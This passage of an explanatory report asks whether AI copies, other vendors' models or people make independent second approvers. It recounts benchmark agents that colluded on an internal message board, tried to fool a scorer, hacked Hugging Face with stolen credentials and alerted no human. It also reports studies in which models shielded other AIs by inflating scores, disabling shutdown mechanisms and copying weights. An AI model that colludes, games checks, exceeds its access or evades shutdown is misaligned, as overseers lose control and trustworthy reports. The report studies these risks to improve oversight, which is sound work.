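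Two people may well be more independent than two models. Kohli's factor of two is better read as a generous estimate for strangers than as a measurement of colleagues.

### Finding a model that errs differently

If a developer's name is a poor guide, the company might be able to find a suitable partner for its model by comparing models' ordinary writing. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Ross Tieman and Evan Markou had 38 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times, then used a text-compression program to compare the answers.

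Such a program saves space by exploiting patterns it has already met. If two texts share many patterns, the second takes up little extra space once the program has processed the first. Writing C for compressed length, the distance between texts *x* and *y* is

(C(*x* and *y* together) − the smaller of C(*x*) and C(*y*)) / the larger of C(*x*) and C(*y*)

Two texts that compress to 1,000 bytes each and 1,700 bytes together have a distance of 0.7. Part of this distance reflects only how often each text uses particular characters. To remove that part, Tieman and Markou scrambled every text, measured the distances again, and kept only the part of the original distances that the scrambled texts did not predict. They interpret this remainder as a sign of how differently two models generate text.

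Tieman and Markou then tested the same models on ten benchmarks and counted how often each pair gave the same wrong answer. They corrected for how strongly each question's wrong answers attracted the other models, which avoids the problem of tempting answers in the leaderboard figures. On all ten benchmarks, models that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers, after allowing for accuracy and differences in meaning. The corrected rate of shared failure was 0.167 for the most similar group of pairs and 0.086 for the most different. Even the most different pairs failed together more often than chance predicts.

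The relation is weak, though. The average rank correlation was −0.22, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation, and the correlation was clearly below zero on only four of the ten benchmarks. The result also depends on the scrambling step. Without it, more distant pairs shared slightly more failures. The measure describes what models write, not how developers made them, and two models with very different histories could write alike. Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing distant partners makes a real system safer.

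The company could use such a measure to shortlist models without access to anyone's weights or training data. It could then run its own test requests and count how often two models fail on the same one.

### Why separate developers' models converge

Goel and colleagues leave open why models grow more alike as they improve. One of several plausible causes is that developers take much of their training text from the same public internet. If a popular tutorial wrongly explains when an old backup is safe to delete, and hundreds of sites repeat it, models from every developer may learn the same mistake.

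Developers also train their models in similar ways and toward similar goals, often aiming to do well on the same benchmarks. The stronger trend among instruction-trained models fits this explanation. Architecture may matter less, since a preliminary analysis by Goel and colleagues suggests that changing it may not be enough to make models more diverse. Kim and colleagues did find more matching errors between models with the same architecture, but some of those models may also derive from the same earlier model.

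Models also learn from each other's outputs. In *distillation*, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a more capable teacher. Goel and colleagues left out pairs of models from the same developer partly for this reason. But a developer can also train on a competitor's outputs, and the public internet now includes text written by AI models.

Outsiders can't always tell when two models are related. In the Helm data, Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. On those questions, pairing the two models would have been almost no better than pairing two copies of one.

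### Hidden traits

A model trained on another model's outputs can pick up its traits as well as its mistakes. In *subliminal learning*, this happens even though the training data seems unrelated to the trait. In a typical experiment, researchers give a teacher model a preference, such as a preference for cats, and have it write sequences of numbers. They remove everything except the numbers and train a student model on what is left. The student then names the cat as its favorite animal far more often than it did before training.

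Cloud and colleagues, who introduced the effect in 2025, found that it largely requires the teacher and student to share a base model, the model from which further training starts. Later work has found exceptions, most of them weak. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes two students trained on the same million number sequences, generated by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The student built on that Qwen model named the cat in 57 to 80 percent of its answers. The student built on Meta's Llama did so in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training.

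*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) varied what teacher and student had in common, using models small enough to train many times. It counted the runs in which the student's preference exceeded that of every control student. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, this happened in 97 percent of runs, with a median increase of 35.3 percentage points. When one was Pythia and the other was OLMo, which has a different architecture, it happened in 14 percent of runs, with a median increase of 2.5 points.

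Other experiments found no transfer between different models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports none between Qwen and OLMo in either direction. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), skill at counting letters passed from a Qwen model to a copy of itself but not to a Nemotron model. The Nemotron model scored 9.5 percent, and its control scored 9.3 percent. Traits may pass between different models more readily through ordinary prose than through numbers, since Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered text.

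Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adding a small set of weights instead of changing the existing ones. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find it when training all the weights, though in a much smaller model. Nief and colleagues also found that the trait generally appeared only when the test began with the same instructions as the training. This makes the effect a less reliable way to spread a trait, but it also makes the trait harder to screen for, because a company that tests a model under different instructions could miss it.

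Suppose someone has given the company's model, and so every copy of it, a hidden disposition to approve anything that frees storage. A reviewer from another developer may share some of that disposition if it was built on the same base model or trained on the company model's outputs. An unrelated reviewer probably has little or none of it. Many products run on another developer's open model, so the company should find out which base model each vendor uses.

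### A second vendor, a copy and a person

A second vendor's model is usually a better check on errors than a copy. In the online shop's data, a judge repeated about 59 percent of another judge's errors when only the prompt differed and about 42 percent when the model differed. A fully independent judge would have repeated 12 percent, so changing the model closed a little over a third of the gap between a copy and full independence. This is a real improvement if the second model is about as accurate as the first and not nearly identical to it.

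Using a second model from a different developer also partly protects against compromise, because tampering with one developer's weights doesn't change the other's. It protects only partly against deceptive requests, because inputs that mislead one model often mislead others. Accountability hardly changes, except that each developer can answer for flaws in its own model.

Shared errors alone would not rule out treating the second vendor's model as a second person, because people's errors are also far from independent. The larger gap in the evidence concerns motive. The leaderboards, Kohli's panel and the compression study all measure mistakes, so they don't cover a model that knowingly approves an improper deletion. The experiments on subliminal learning come closer because they track preferences passing from one model to another, but a preference for cats is very different from a willingness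 to help another model break the rules.

The earlier model of deterrence shows which number is missing. There, *s* was the chance that the agent's willingness to do wrong comes from its weights, in which case a copy was sure to agree. Let *r* be the chance that another developer's model would also agree in that case. The chance that the reviewer agrees then becomes

*a* = *sr* + (1 − *sr*) × 0.05

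For copies, *r* is 1. With a penalty ten times the gain, an improper proposal is worth making only if *sr* is above about 0.90, so an *r* of 0.8 would deter even an agent that was certain its willingness came from its weights. With a penalty equal to the gain, the threshold falls to 0.47, and an *r* of 0.8 would not deter that agent.

None of these studies measures *r*, and an error correlation can't be used to estimate it. Two models may make the same mistakes in chemistry but differ in what they will go along with, or make different mistakes but both give way to a persistent colleague because their developers trained them to be cooperative. To estimate *r*, researchers would have to collect cases in which one model knowingly goes along with an improper act, put another developer's model in the same position, and count how often it does the same.

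## Whether AI instances refuse or report one another

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents at OpenAI took part in an attack on Hugging Face's computer systems. Most were copies of one model, and many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their instructions. The attack was not an experiment, so there is no control group. But it is much closer than any accuracy test to the situation a two-person rule guards against, in which one party knowingly does wrong and the other has to object.

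*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, one for each agent. The transcripts include the agents' *chains of thought*, the text a model writes while working through a problem.

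### How the agents came to attack Hugging Face

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each agent received a target program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve hidden data, called the "flag". The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the targets can't be broken in the required way, which they had not intended. Many agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

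OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but the agents found that they could leave messages in an internal system they all used. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never implemented that check. Agents on the message board spent days trying to fool the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to learn how the scorer worked.

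When the attack began, 533 agents had been active on the board for at least four hours. More than 90 percent of them quickly joined in, although some may have taken part only briefly. Two of these agents picked at random would both have been participants at least 81 percent of the time. The others did not necessarily refuse, since they may have been busy with their own tasks.

### Agents that held back

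The agents generally knew that they were breaking the rules. The investigators checked between 10 and 30 transcripts for signs of this and found that agents often described their conduct as unintended. They found no agent that thought hacking Hugging Face was part of the assignment. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that declined to take part in the attack. It worked out that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face and concluded that it should avoid malicious activity. Its refusal did not stop the attack, because the other agents did not need its consent. Under a two-person rule, the same refusal would have blocked the act, provided that the proposer could not ask someone else.

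Another agent obtained a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's running machines. It decided against doing either because of the "huge ethical risks", but carried on with the rest of the attack.

In a third case, an agent asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. Another agent vetoed the email as *social engineering*, which means manipulating a person to get past security, and the first agent obeyed. Its notes name the objector as 38148C, which is also the name of the agent that found the first working Hugging Face credentials and the first way into the company's systems. The same agent seems to have helped make a break-in possible and objected to a misleading email. A company therefore can't assume that a reviewer that refuses to deceive a customer will also refuse an improper deletion.

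Such objections were rare, and agents often overrode their own. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A two-person rule depends on the second party objecting to a partner's breach, but this agent took its peers' breach as a reason to join in.

### Vetoes and pressure on the board

The agents developed their own rules for approving one another's actions. An agent could claim a shared resource, tell others to hold off or veto a proposal. These rules sometimes worked. In one case, an agent wanted to replace a missing file that belonged to another agent that was not responding. It announced a countdown and went ahead only after nobody objected.

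Another agent proposed a riskier step and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. Nobody answered, so it proceeded. Later, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically to prevent impersonation, and at least one appears to have acted on a signed authorization without checking the signature. Nurses who sign for a dose they haven't calculated make a similar mistake. The company with the backups can require explicit approval, so that silence counts as a refusal.

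The agents also put pressure on one another. Some of the board's experiments were likely to ruin an agent's chance of completing its task, so recruiters looked for volunteers among agents with little computing budget left. One agent agreed to such an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another pressed it to keep its word, arguing that its own score was already lost and that the result would help hundreds of others. The reluctant agent wrote that its "gut" was against it but decided to honor the commitment. A second reluctant agent, which still had a very large budget, doubted that the sacrifice was worthwhile but also gave in after others urged it on.

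The agents in these cases were risking their own tasks rather than approving someone else's action, but the cases show that an instance's first refusal may not last if a peer can keep arguing. The company should therefore limit the agent's replies to the reviewer's objections, perhaps by allowing one reply and then sending the dispute to an administrator.

Letting only one partner profit helped keep people honest in the dice game, but the agents' willingness to make sacrifices limits this remedy. Many agents on the board shared discoveries that had no clear benefit for their own task, and some put that task at risk. Giving the reviewer no stake in the deletion may therefore do less to keep it honest than it would with a person.

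### Nobody told a person

A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting humans to the hacking, cheating or other unwanted activity, but none did. The deterrence model depends on the risk of being reported, and in these transcripts that risk was close to zero.

Wijk and colleagues list three main reasons why agents did not report, which an AI analyst drew from the transcripts. Some agents wrote that reporting was not their task. Others saw no easy way to report, since they were running in an automated test with no user to write to. A few raised the matter on the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority. One of these agents called for urgent containment after it found a private key in some logs.

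The lack of a reporting channel is at best a partial explanation. Agents that wrote that they could not report did not look for a way to, even though many agents on the board were finding ways around other obstacles. Still, a member of an Air Force team has a supervisor to report to and a duty to report, and OpenAI's agents apparently had no comparable arrangement. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026), a position paper from a conference on multi-agent systems, argues that AI agents should be able to blow the whistle and that their environments should allow it.

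The company can easily provide the second of these by giving its reviewer a tool that sends a report to an administrator, and telling the reviewer to use it whenever a proposal looks improper. The July transcripts can't show whether the reviewer would do so.

### Shared weights, shared tasks and contact

About 95 percent of the attackers were instances of a research model that OpenAI called "highly persistent" and did not intend to release. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not built this model to display dangerous behavior. The other attackers were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, but for the test OpenAI had switched off the filters that block hacking requests.

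If a model's weights dispose it to go along with peers, hundreds of its copies would probably do so together. But the agents also had similar tasks, many faced the same obstacle, and they shared a false belief about the scorer. An AI analyst classified the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive per agent. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 25 were acting on an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help their peers. The investigators had no time to check these figures carefully. If they are roughly right, nearly all the agents had a reason of their own to join, just as the missile officers at Malmstrom all had a reason to share test answers.

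The agents also influenced each other. They read each other's arguments and could see that others had already joined. One OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted requests from strangers. If so, the agents' weights and their contact with each other would both be responsible, because training made them inclined to collaborate and the messages prompted them to do so.

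The agents on the board were also not a random sample. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the board were at most about 6 percent of the total. Most of them had impossible tasks and had already started looking for a way to cheat. The other agents presumably included many copies of the same two models, so the weights alone did not determine which instances ended up on the board, though they may have determined what an instance did once it got there.

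The incident therefore can't supply either of the numbers missing from the deterrence model. It doesn't show how often willingness comes from the weights, because the agents shared so much else. It also doesn't show how often a different developer's model would go along, because both models came from OpenAI and their instances were in contact. There is weak evidence that the two models differed. GPT-5.6 Sol accounts for 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in the most complete set, or about 10 percent, but only about 5 percent of the attackers. Its instances may have been less willing to join, or fewer of them may still have been running when the attack began.

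A replay could separate these causes. Researchers would restore an agent's context from the moment before it found the board, then run the agent again many times from there. In some runs they would remove the other agents' messages, in others they would make the task solvable, and in others they would substitute a different model. If the research model still attacked Hugging Face even when its task was solvable and it saw no messages from other agents, its weights would be the likely cause. But OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and restricted research access to it, so the investigators could not run it.

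The company's reviewer would also be in a very different position from these agents, with a fresh context, no impossible task of its own and instructions to look for objections. The 90 percent joining rate is therefore a poor forecast of how often it would approve an improper deletion. But like these agents, the reviewer could recognize a breach, write that it is a breach and still go along with it. A company that tests only whether its reviewer notices improper requests would miss this.

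### A participant as investigator

Most of the transcripts were very long, and the investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices. They gave much of the analysis to instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part. OpenAI provided free use of the model, which the investigators estimated was worth about $400,000.

The analysts made mistakes, such as overlooking a large amount of data for one chart. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made it look harmless. The first analyst did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it replied that the first might have overstated the problem, because the agent had obtained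 approval from the board.

This small episode is close to the arrangement that the company with the backups is considering. A second instance checked the first one's work and moved the conclusion further in the wrong direction. It also accepted the wrongdoers' approval of one another as an excuse. A fresh context, the usual remedy, may not have helped, because an analyst has to read the transcript, which contains the agent's justifications. A company that uses another copy of the reviewer to investigate a bad approval faces the same problem.

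Wijk and colleagues saw no analyst lie, but were not confident they would have noticed. They also point out that reading about collusion might have made it more likely. They checked parts of the work by hand, though the material was often hard to follow.

The analysts' charitable bias is more likely to make them exaggerate the agents' scruples than hide them, so it gives no reason to think that many agents tried to alert a person. Ordinary oversights are a greater worry, because a search for agents that had tampered with their transcripts missed at least one that the investigators already knew about. The search for attempts to alert humans may have missed some as well.

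Critics asked whether the investigators could have used another developer's model. Judging by the evidence on correlated errors, such a model would probably have caught some of what GPT-5.6 Sol missed, and it would not have been involved in the events. Whichever model they used, the investigators could also have measured the bias by mixing in transcripts whose contents they already knew and counting how often the analysts described them correctly.

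### Who set the terms

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, June 26 to July 13, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions to investigate. Those questions did not include how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed the investigators to quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrase many others.

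Some critics argued that nobody should call a report written on these terms independent, since the company under investigation could edit it and decide whether to invite the investigators again. Others objected to the dates the investigation covered. OpenAI has said that agents used unsanctioned message boards in training from May onward, and Wijk and colleagues note that agents were already leaving each other messages on June 26, the first day in scope. These critics argued that most of the period in which the agents learned to collaborate was out of scope, and that the investigators should have withdrawn if they could not examine it.

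In the investigators' defense, they disclosed the terms and took no payment apart from free use of the model. When they found that their first transcripts covered only a minority of the activity, OpenAI invited them back and supplied about 1,200 more, which partly overlapped with the first set. They say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. But they admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their decisions about the text.

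The restrictions hinder explaining the agents' conduct more than describing it. The transcripts are good evidence that hundreds of agents joined the attack, but much weaker evidence of why they did. OpenAI also removed some of the information about how it had trained the research model, which would help show whether the disposition to go along was already in the model's weights before the agents interacted.

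### Tests of reporting

*AI Snitches Get Glitches* (2026) describes two controlled tests of whether AI agents report serious wrongdoing. SnitchBench shows an agent evidence of great harm and counts how often it contacts government authorities or the media. WhistleBench also counts unauthorized attempts to record the evidence in files, and varies the task's complexity, the moral framing, the instructions and the available tools.

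The variation in tools and instructions is useful, because the agents in July gave the lack of a reporting channel and the limits of their task as reasons for staying silent. But a company that relies on a two-person rule wants its reviewer to report a partner's breach to a supervisor, not a newspaper, even when the breach is far less dramatic than those in SnitchBench. A model might contact the authorities about a great harm but ignore an unapproved deletion, or report breaches faithfully within the company but never contact anyone outside it.

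### Tests of shielding

Other experiments give a model a chance to protect another AI system. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that every model tested, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, did so in some way without being told to. The models deliberately introduced errors into their answers, disabled shutdown mechanisms, pretended to comply and copied another model's weights elsewhere. Toback (2026), in *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That*, describes one of the scenarios, in which a fictional company tells Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server, which would shut down another AI.

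The Russian newspaper article *ИИ своих не бросает* (Kommersant) describes a version that resembles a checker's job. The researchers asked models to review another AI's work and shut that AI down if it had made too many errors. The models inflated its scores or redid its work themselves. This differs from the unintended leniency in the scoring experiments because the reviewer had been told that a low score would lead to a shutdown.

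Rambler's *ИИ-модели без команды начали защищать друг друга от отключения*, a Russian news report, says that Gemini 3 Flash interfered with another AI's shutdown in about 15 percent of cases when the two were not partners, and almost always when it regarded the other as an ally. The Claude models more often objected openly that the shutdown was unethical. An open objection is much less of a problem for a company than a falsified score, because an administrator can read and overrule it.

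It is unclear why the models did this. The researchers told Fortune (2026) that the cause might be a general aversion to harming other agents or "something resembling AI solidarity". Roman Dushkin, the head of a Russian IT company, suggested a simpler explanation to Kommersant. The experiments called the other system a "peer", which can mean a network node or an equal, and the second meaning may have prompted the models to imitate human loyalty. This is plausible because a label also raised scores in the story experiment. Repeating the tests with a neutral name such as "process 7" would show how much of the effect depends on the word.

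The models in these experiments protected a different model, not a copy of themselves, so a reviewer from a second vendor may also shield the company's agent. This also makes it harder to deter an agent by threatening to shut it down, because a reviewer that knows of the threat may hide the offense. The company can reduce this risk by not telling the reviewer what will happen to the agent and by letting an administrator decide the consequences.

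### Regard for a model's own family

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) comes closest to comparing how models treat copies and strangers. The researchers placed five models in seven settings with other AI agents and measured *welfare regard*, a disposition to consider how one's actions might benefit or harm others, for their own sake. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the most. For example, it was the most likely to support an agent that expressed distress and, when designing experiments on other models, to give them a way to leave.

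Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more regard for instances of their own model family than for those of other families. This is a reason to expect that, at least with these two models, a same-family reviewer would protect the agent more than an outside reviewer would. But Cassel and colleagues measured only behavior that looked considerate, and a model that comforts a distressed agent might still report it for breaking a rule. They also say it is unclear whether regard for welfare played any part in the Hugging Face attack.

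In the constitution it published in January 2026, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic tells Claude to monitor other models, including its own copies, without special leniency. It also asks Claude to report rogue behavior by other AIs to the people in charge, even if they haven't asked. A two-person rule requires much the same of the second party. But a model may not behave as its developer intends. The agents in ExploitGym also had clear instructions, and they discussed them at length while looking for ways around them.

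None of these studies measures how often a model reports a copy of itself. The company could test this by sending its own reviewer each improper proposal four times, described as coming from a copy, a related model, another vendor's model and a person. It would give the reviewer a reporting tool and count approvals, silent refusals and reports separately, because a reviewer that refuses every proposal but reports none would protect the archive that day but leave the agent free to try again.

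### Agents in conflict

Instances do not always side with one another. According to Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026), Anthropic gave several agents access to one computer system and told them to rewrite the same program in different programming languages, without at first telling them about each other. Within four hours of noticing each other, the agents had concluded that the others were interfering on purpose, and they began shutting down each other's processes.

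In the Hugging Face incident, most agents had the same goal and helped each other, whereas in Anthropic's experiment, one agent could succeed only if the others failed. How instances treat each other evidently depends a good deal on their tasks, which a company can choose. The company with the backups could give its reviewer the task of preserving data, so that every deletion conflicts with the reviewer's goal. That would make collusion less likely, but the reviewer might resist proper deletions as strongly as improper ones, and an administrator would have to settle each dispute.

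## One person and one AI as the pair: trials and current rules

A company that distrusts a second copy of its model can ask a database administrator for the second approval. The administrator does not share the model's weights, and the company can question or dismiss an administrator who approves something improper. But the administrator will usually know what the AI concluded before approving, and may simply agree with it.

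### One radiologist and one AI

The closest controlled evidence comes from breast-cancer screening. In the Swedish and British programs, two readers normally examine each mammogram. If both call it normal, the woman gets the all-clear, so the all-clear resembles an act that needs two approvals. A missed cancer is like an improper deletion that both approvers let through, and a false alarm is like a proper deletion that one of them blocks. The main difference from a two-person rule is that one reader's objection usually leads to a discussion between two readers, who can overrule it.

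The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes the rule for the AI group. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could also use the software's findings.

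Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the trial's main result, the rate of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening missed and that were found before the next round or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per thousand women screened with AI and 1.76 per thousand screened without it. The data are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer interval cancers with AI to 18 percent more, which just met the trial's target of ruling out a 20 percent increase. Reading with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for standard reading, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women.

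*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the trial's earlier reports. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 without it, and cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent. Screening with AI therefore found 1.4 more cancers per thousand women, but only 0.2 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the difference may be cancers found one screening round early, and some may be cancers that would never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

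These are good results for AI in screening, but MASAI still used two human readers for the most suspicious examinations. An equivalent policy for the company would let one administrator and an AI approve routine deletions, but require two administrators for the riskiest ones.

An earlier Stockholm study, ScreenTrustCAD, tested this pairing of one radiologist with one AI. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, had two radiologists and an AI system each independently read the mammograms of 55,581 women. If any of the three found something suspicious, two radiologists discussed the case with access to all the AI's information. Because every woman had all three readings, the researchers could work out which cancers each combination of readers would have found.

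| Readers | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 |
| AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 |

Karolinska Institutet's *More cases of breast cancer can be found* (2023) reports that one radiologist with AI recalled 6 percent fewer healthy women than two radiologists. The hospital adopted this arrangement in June 2023. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* advises against combining the two Swedish trials and a Korean one into a single estimate, because they were designed to answer different questions.

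In the Stockholm study, the AI found 19 cancers that the two radiologists missed, and the radiologists found 23 that the AI missed. The study could count a cancer only if at least one of the three readers had flagged it. Leaving out cancers that all three missed makes the AI and the radiologists look almost perfectly complementary.

If two radiologists in Stockholm caught 73.8 percent of cancers, as in the MASAI trial, there were about 339 cancers in all, and the radiologists missed about 89. The AI found 19 of those 89, so it missed about 70, or 79 percent. It missed only 9 percent of the cancers that the radiologists found. This estimate is rough because it borrows a figure from a different trial, and some of the 70 were probably invisible at the time of screening. Even so, the AI seems to have missed mostly the same cancers as the radiologists, as one would expect if some cases are hard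 for every reader.

### When people can overrule the AI

In Stockholm, people still made the final decision on whether to recall a woman. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. They used past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centers, kept the first reader's original decision, and replaced the second reader's decision with one from a Google AI tool. Pairs of readers then settled the cases that each center's rules sent to arbitration.

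The researchers counted every cancer that was found within 39 months, including many that nobody could be expected to see at the first screening. Before arbitration, the human and the AI together had flagged 65.4 percent of these cancers, compared with 55.7 percent for two humans. The arbitrators discarded nearly all of the AI's advantage, leaving the figures at 49.2 and 48.0 percent.

The arbitrators had reasons to be skeptical. Before arbitration, the pair with the AI would have recalled 11.8 percent of healthy women, and arbitration brought this down to 3.2 percent. The arbitrators also overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer. Experts had marked the cancer's position for 84 of them, and in 36 of those cases the AI had marked the wrong place, where a radiologist would have seen nothing wrong.

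If the company lets an administrator overrule the AI's refusals, the AI is only a checker, even if the policy calls it something else. If the AI has a veto, its false alarms will stand along with its correct objections, and somebody will soon ask for a way to bypass them. In London, the AI raised the number of arbitrations by 53 percent even without a veto. Warren and colleagues still estimate a 40 percent saving in reading time, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as one reading.

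All of these studies measured error, and none tested motive. No one was trying to hide the tumors, and no radiologist stood to gain from missing one. The studies can't show whether an administrator would stop an AI agent that was determined to get an archive deleted and could tailor its argument to that administrator, or whether an AI would refuse an administrator who wanted to destroy evidence. A person and an AI are unlikely to share a grievance or a paymaster, so there is good reason to expect their motives to be more independent than those of two copies, but this is inferred from their differences, not measured.

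### Following a wrong answer

A person who sees the AI's answer first may no longer judge independently. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but twelve of the next forty were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

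The effect may differ in size in a clinic, because the radiologists knew that no patient would be harmed and the suggestions were wrong much more often than those of a system in real use. Still, a fall that large is hard to dismiss, and experience reduced it but did not eliminate it.

The more relevant danger for a two-person rule is that the AI raises no objection. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71 percent without the AI's help and 39 percent with it. In terms of the earlier formula, seeing the first party's work raised the chance that the second party errs, given that the first has erred, from about 29 to 61 percent. These numbers are only indicative because the study had ten readers and a deliberately difficult set of cases.

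This result is consistent with MASAI, where radiologists also saw the AI's findings and caught more cancers. People can do worse on the cancers the AI misses and still do better on average, if it finds many that they would overlook and misses few that they would have caught. The average is the right measure for a screening program, but a company guarding against a rare, irreversible deletion has to worry about the cases in which the AI has already failed.

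Training may not be enough to prevent this. In another trial in the review, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of instruction in using AI reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them advice with deliberate errors. All of them had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped a little. Bad advice from a colleague can also mislead people. In one experiment, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert.

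There is some evidence that people are *more* suspicious of a machine than of a person. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists act as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. For each case, the second reader saw marks made by either an AI or another radiologist. After the researchers adjusted for whether the first reading was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when it came from the AI. Second readers also corrected more errors when they knew who or what had made the first reading, so the company should tell its administrators when a proposal comes from an AI.

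However, most of this extra scrutiny went to the AI's false alarms. Across both kinds of first reader, the second readers reversed 193 of 394 false alarms but found only 20 of 52 missed cancers. It is easier to dismiss a mark on an image than to notice an unmarked tumor.

The London arbitrators and the British readers in the eye-tracking study fit the same pattern, in which people overruled many of the AI's objections, including correct ones, and searched less effectively where it had raised none. The pattern is tentative because the tasks and systems differed. If it holds for approvals, it is the opposite of what a two-person rule requires, since the person should be hardest to convince when the AI has approved.

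One way to limit the AI's influence is to have the person decide first. The ScreenTrustCAD radiologists gave their first opinions without seeing the AI's, so it could not influence those opinions. But none of these experiments compared people who decided before seeing the AI's answer with people who decided after, so they did not measure how much independence deciding first preserves. Sánchez recommends forming a view before consulting the system, but treats the benefit as a hypothesis.

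The remedy is also harder to apply in the company's case because the AI agent proposes the deletion, so an administrator who receives the request already knows the agent's position. The company could instead show the administrator a list of archives, most of which nobody has proposed to delete, and ask which ones the company still needs. The administrator would then give an opinion before learning what the agent had proposed.

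### Who the rules accept as a second party

Some rules require two people even after a machine has given an answer. Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. The organization using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act makes an exception for police, migration, border and asylum work where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. Its preamble justifies the rule by the serious consequences of a wrong match. The AI doesn't count as either of the two people, so a match confirmed by one administrator and one AI would still need a second person's confirmation.

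Security standards also refer to people, but give different reasons. The 2020 revision of NIST's catalog of security controls, SP 800-53, includes *dual authorization*, which requires two authorized individuals to approve a sensitive command. Its stated purpose is to reduce the risk from insiders, and NIST suggests rotating the duty among people to make collusion harder. The 2021 version of SLSA, a framework for protecting software from tampering, had a highest level that required two trusted persons to agree to every change. The stated reasons were to catch mistakes and deter bad behavior. An AI that was excellent at finding mistakes would serve only part of either rule's purpose.

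GitHub, a site where companies store and review code, has gone further toward accepting an AI. A company can require one or more approvals before anyone merges a proposed change into the main code. GitHub (2022) let administrators stop automated workflows from giving these approvals, so that a user could not use one to merge a change that no other user had reviewed.

Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, could at first comment on pull requests but not approve them. In September 2026, GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) that Copilot's approval can count toward the required number in the same way as a teammate's. The feature is in public preview and off by default. Administrators who turn it on can limit it to certain files, and an approval lapses if anyone adds to the change afterwards. The announcement gives no reason why an AI should count as a second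 party.

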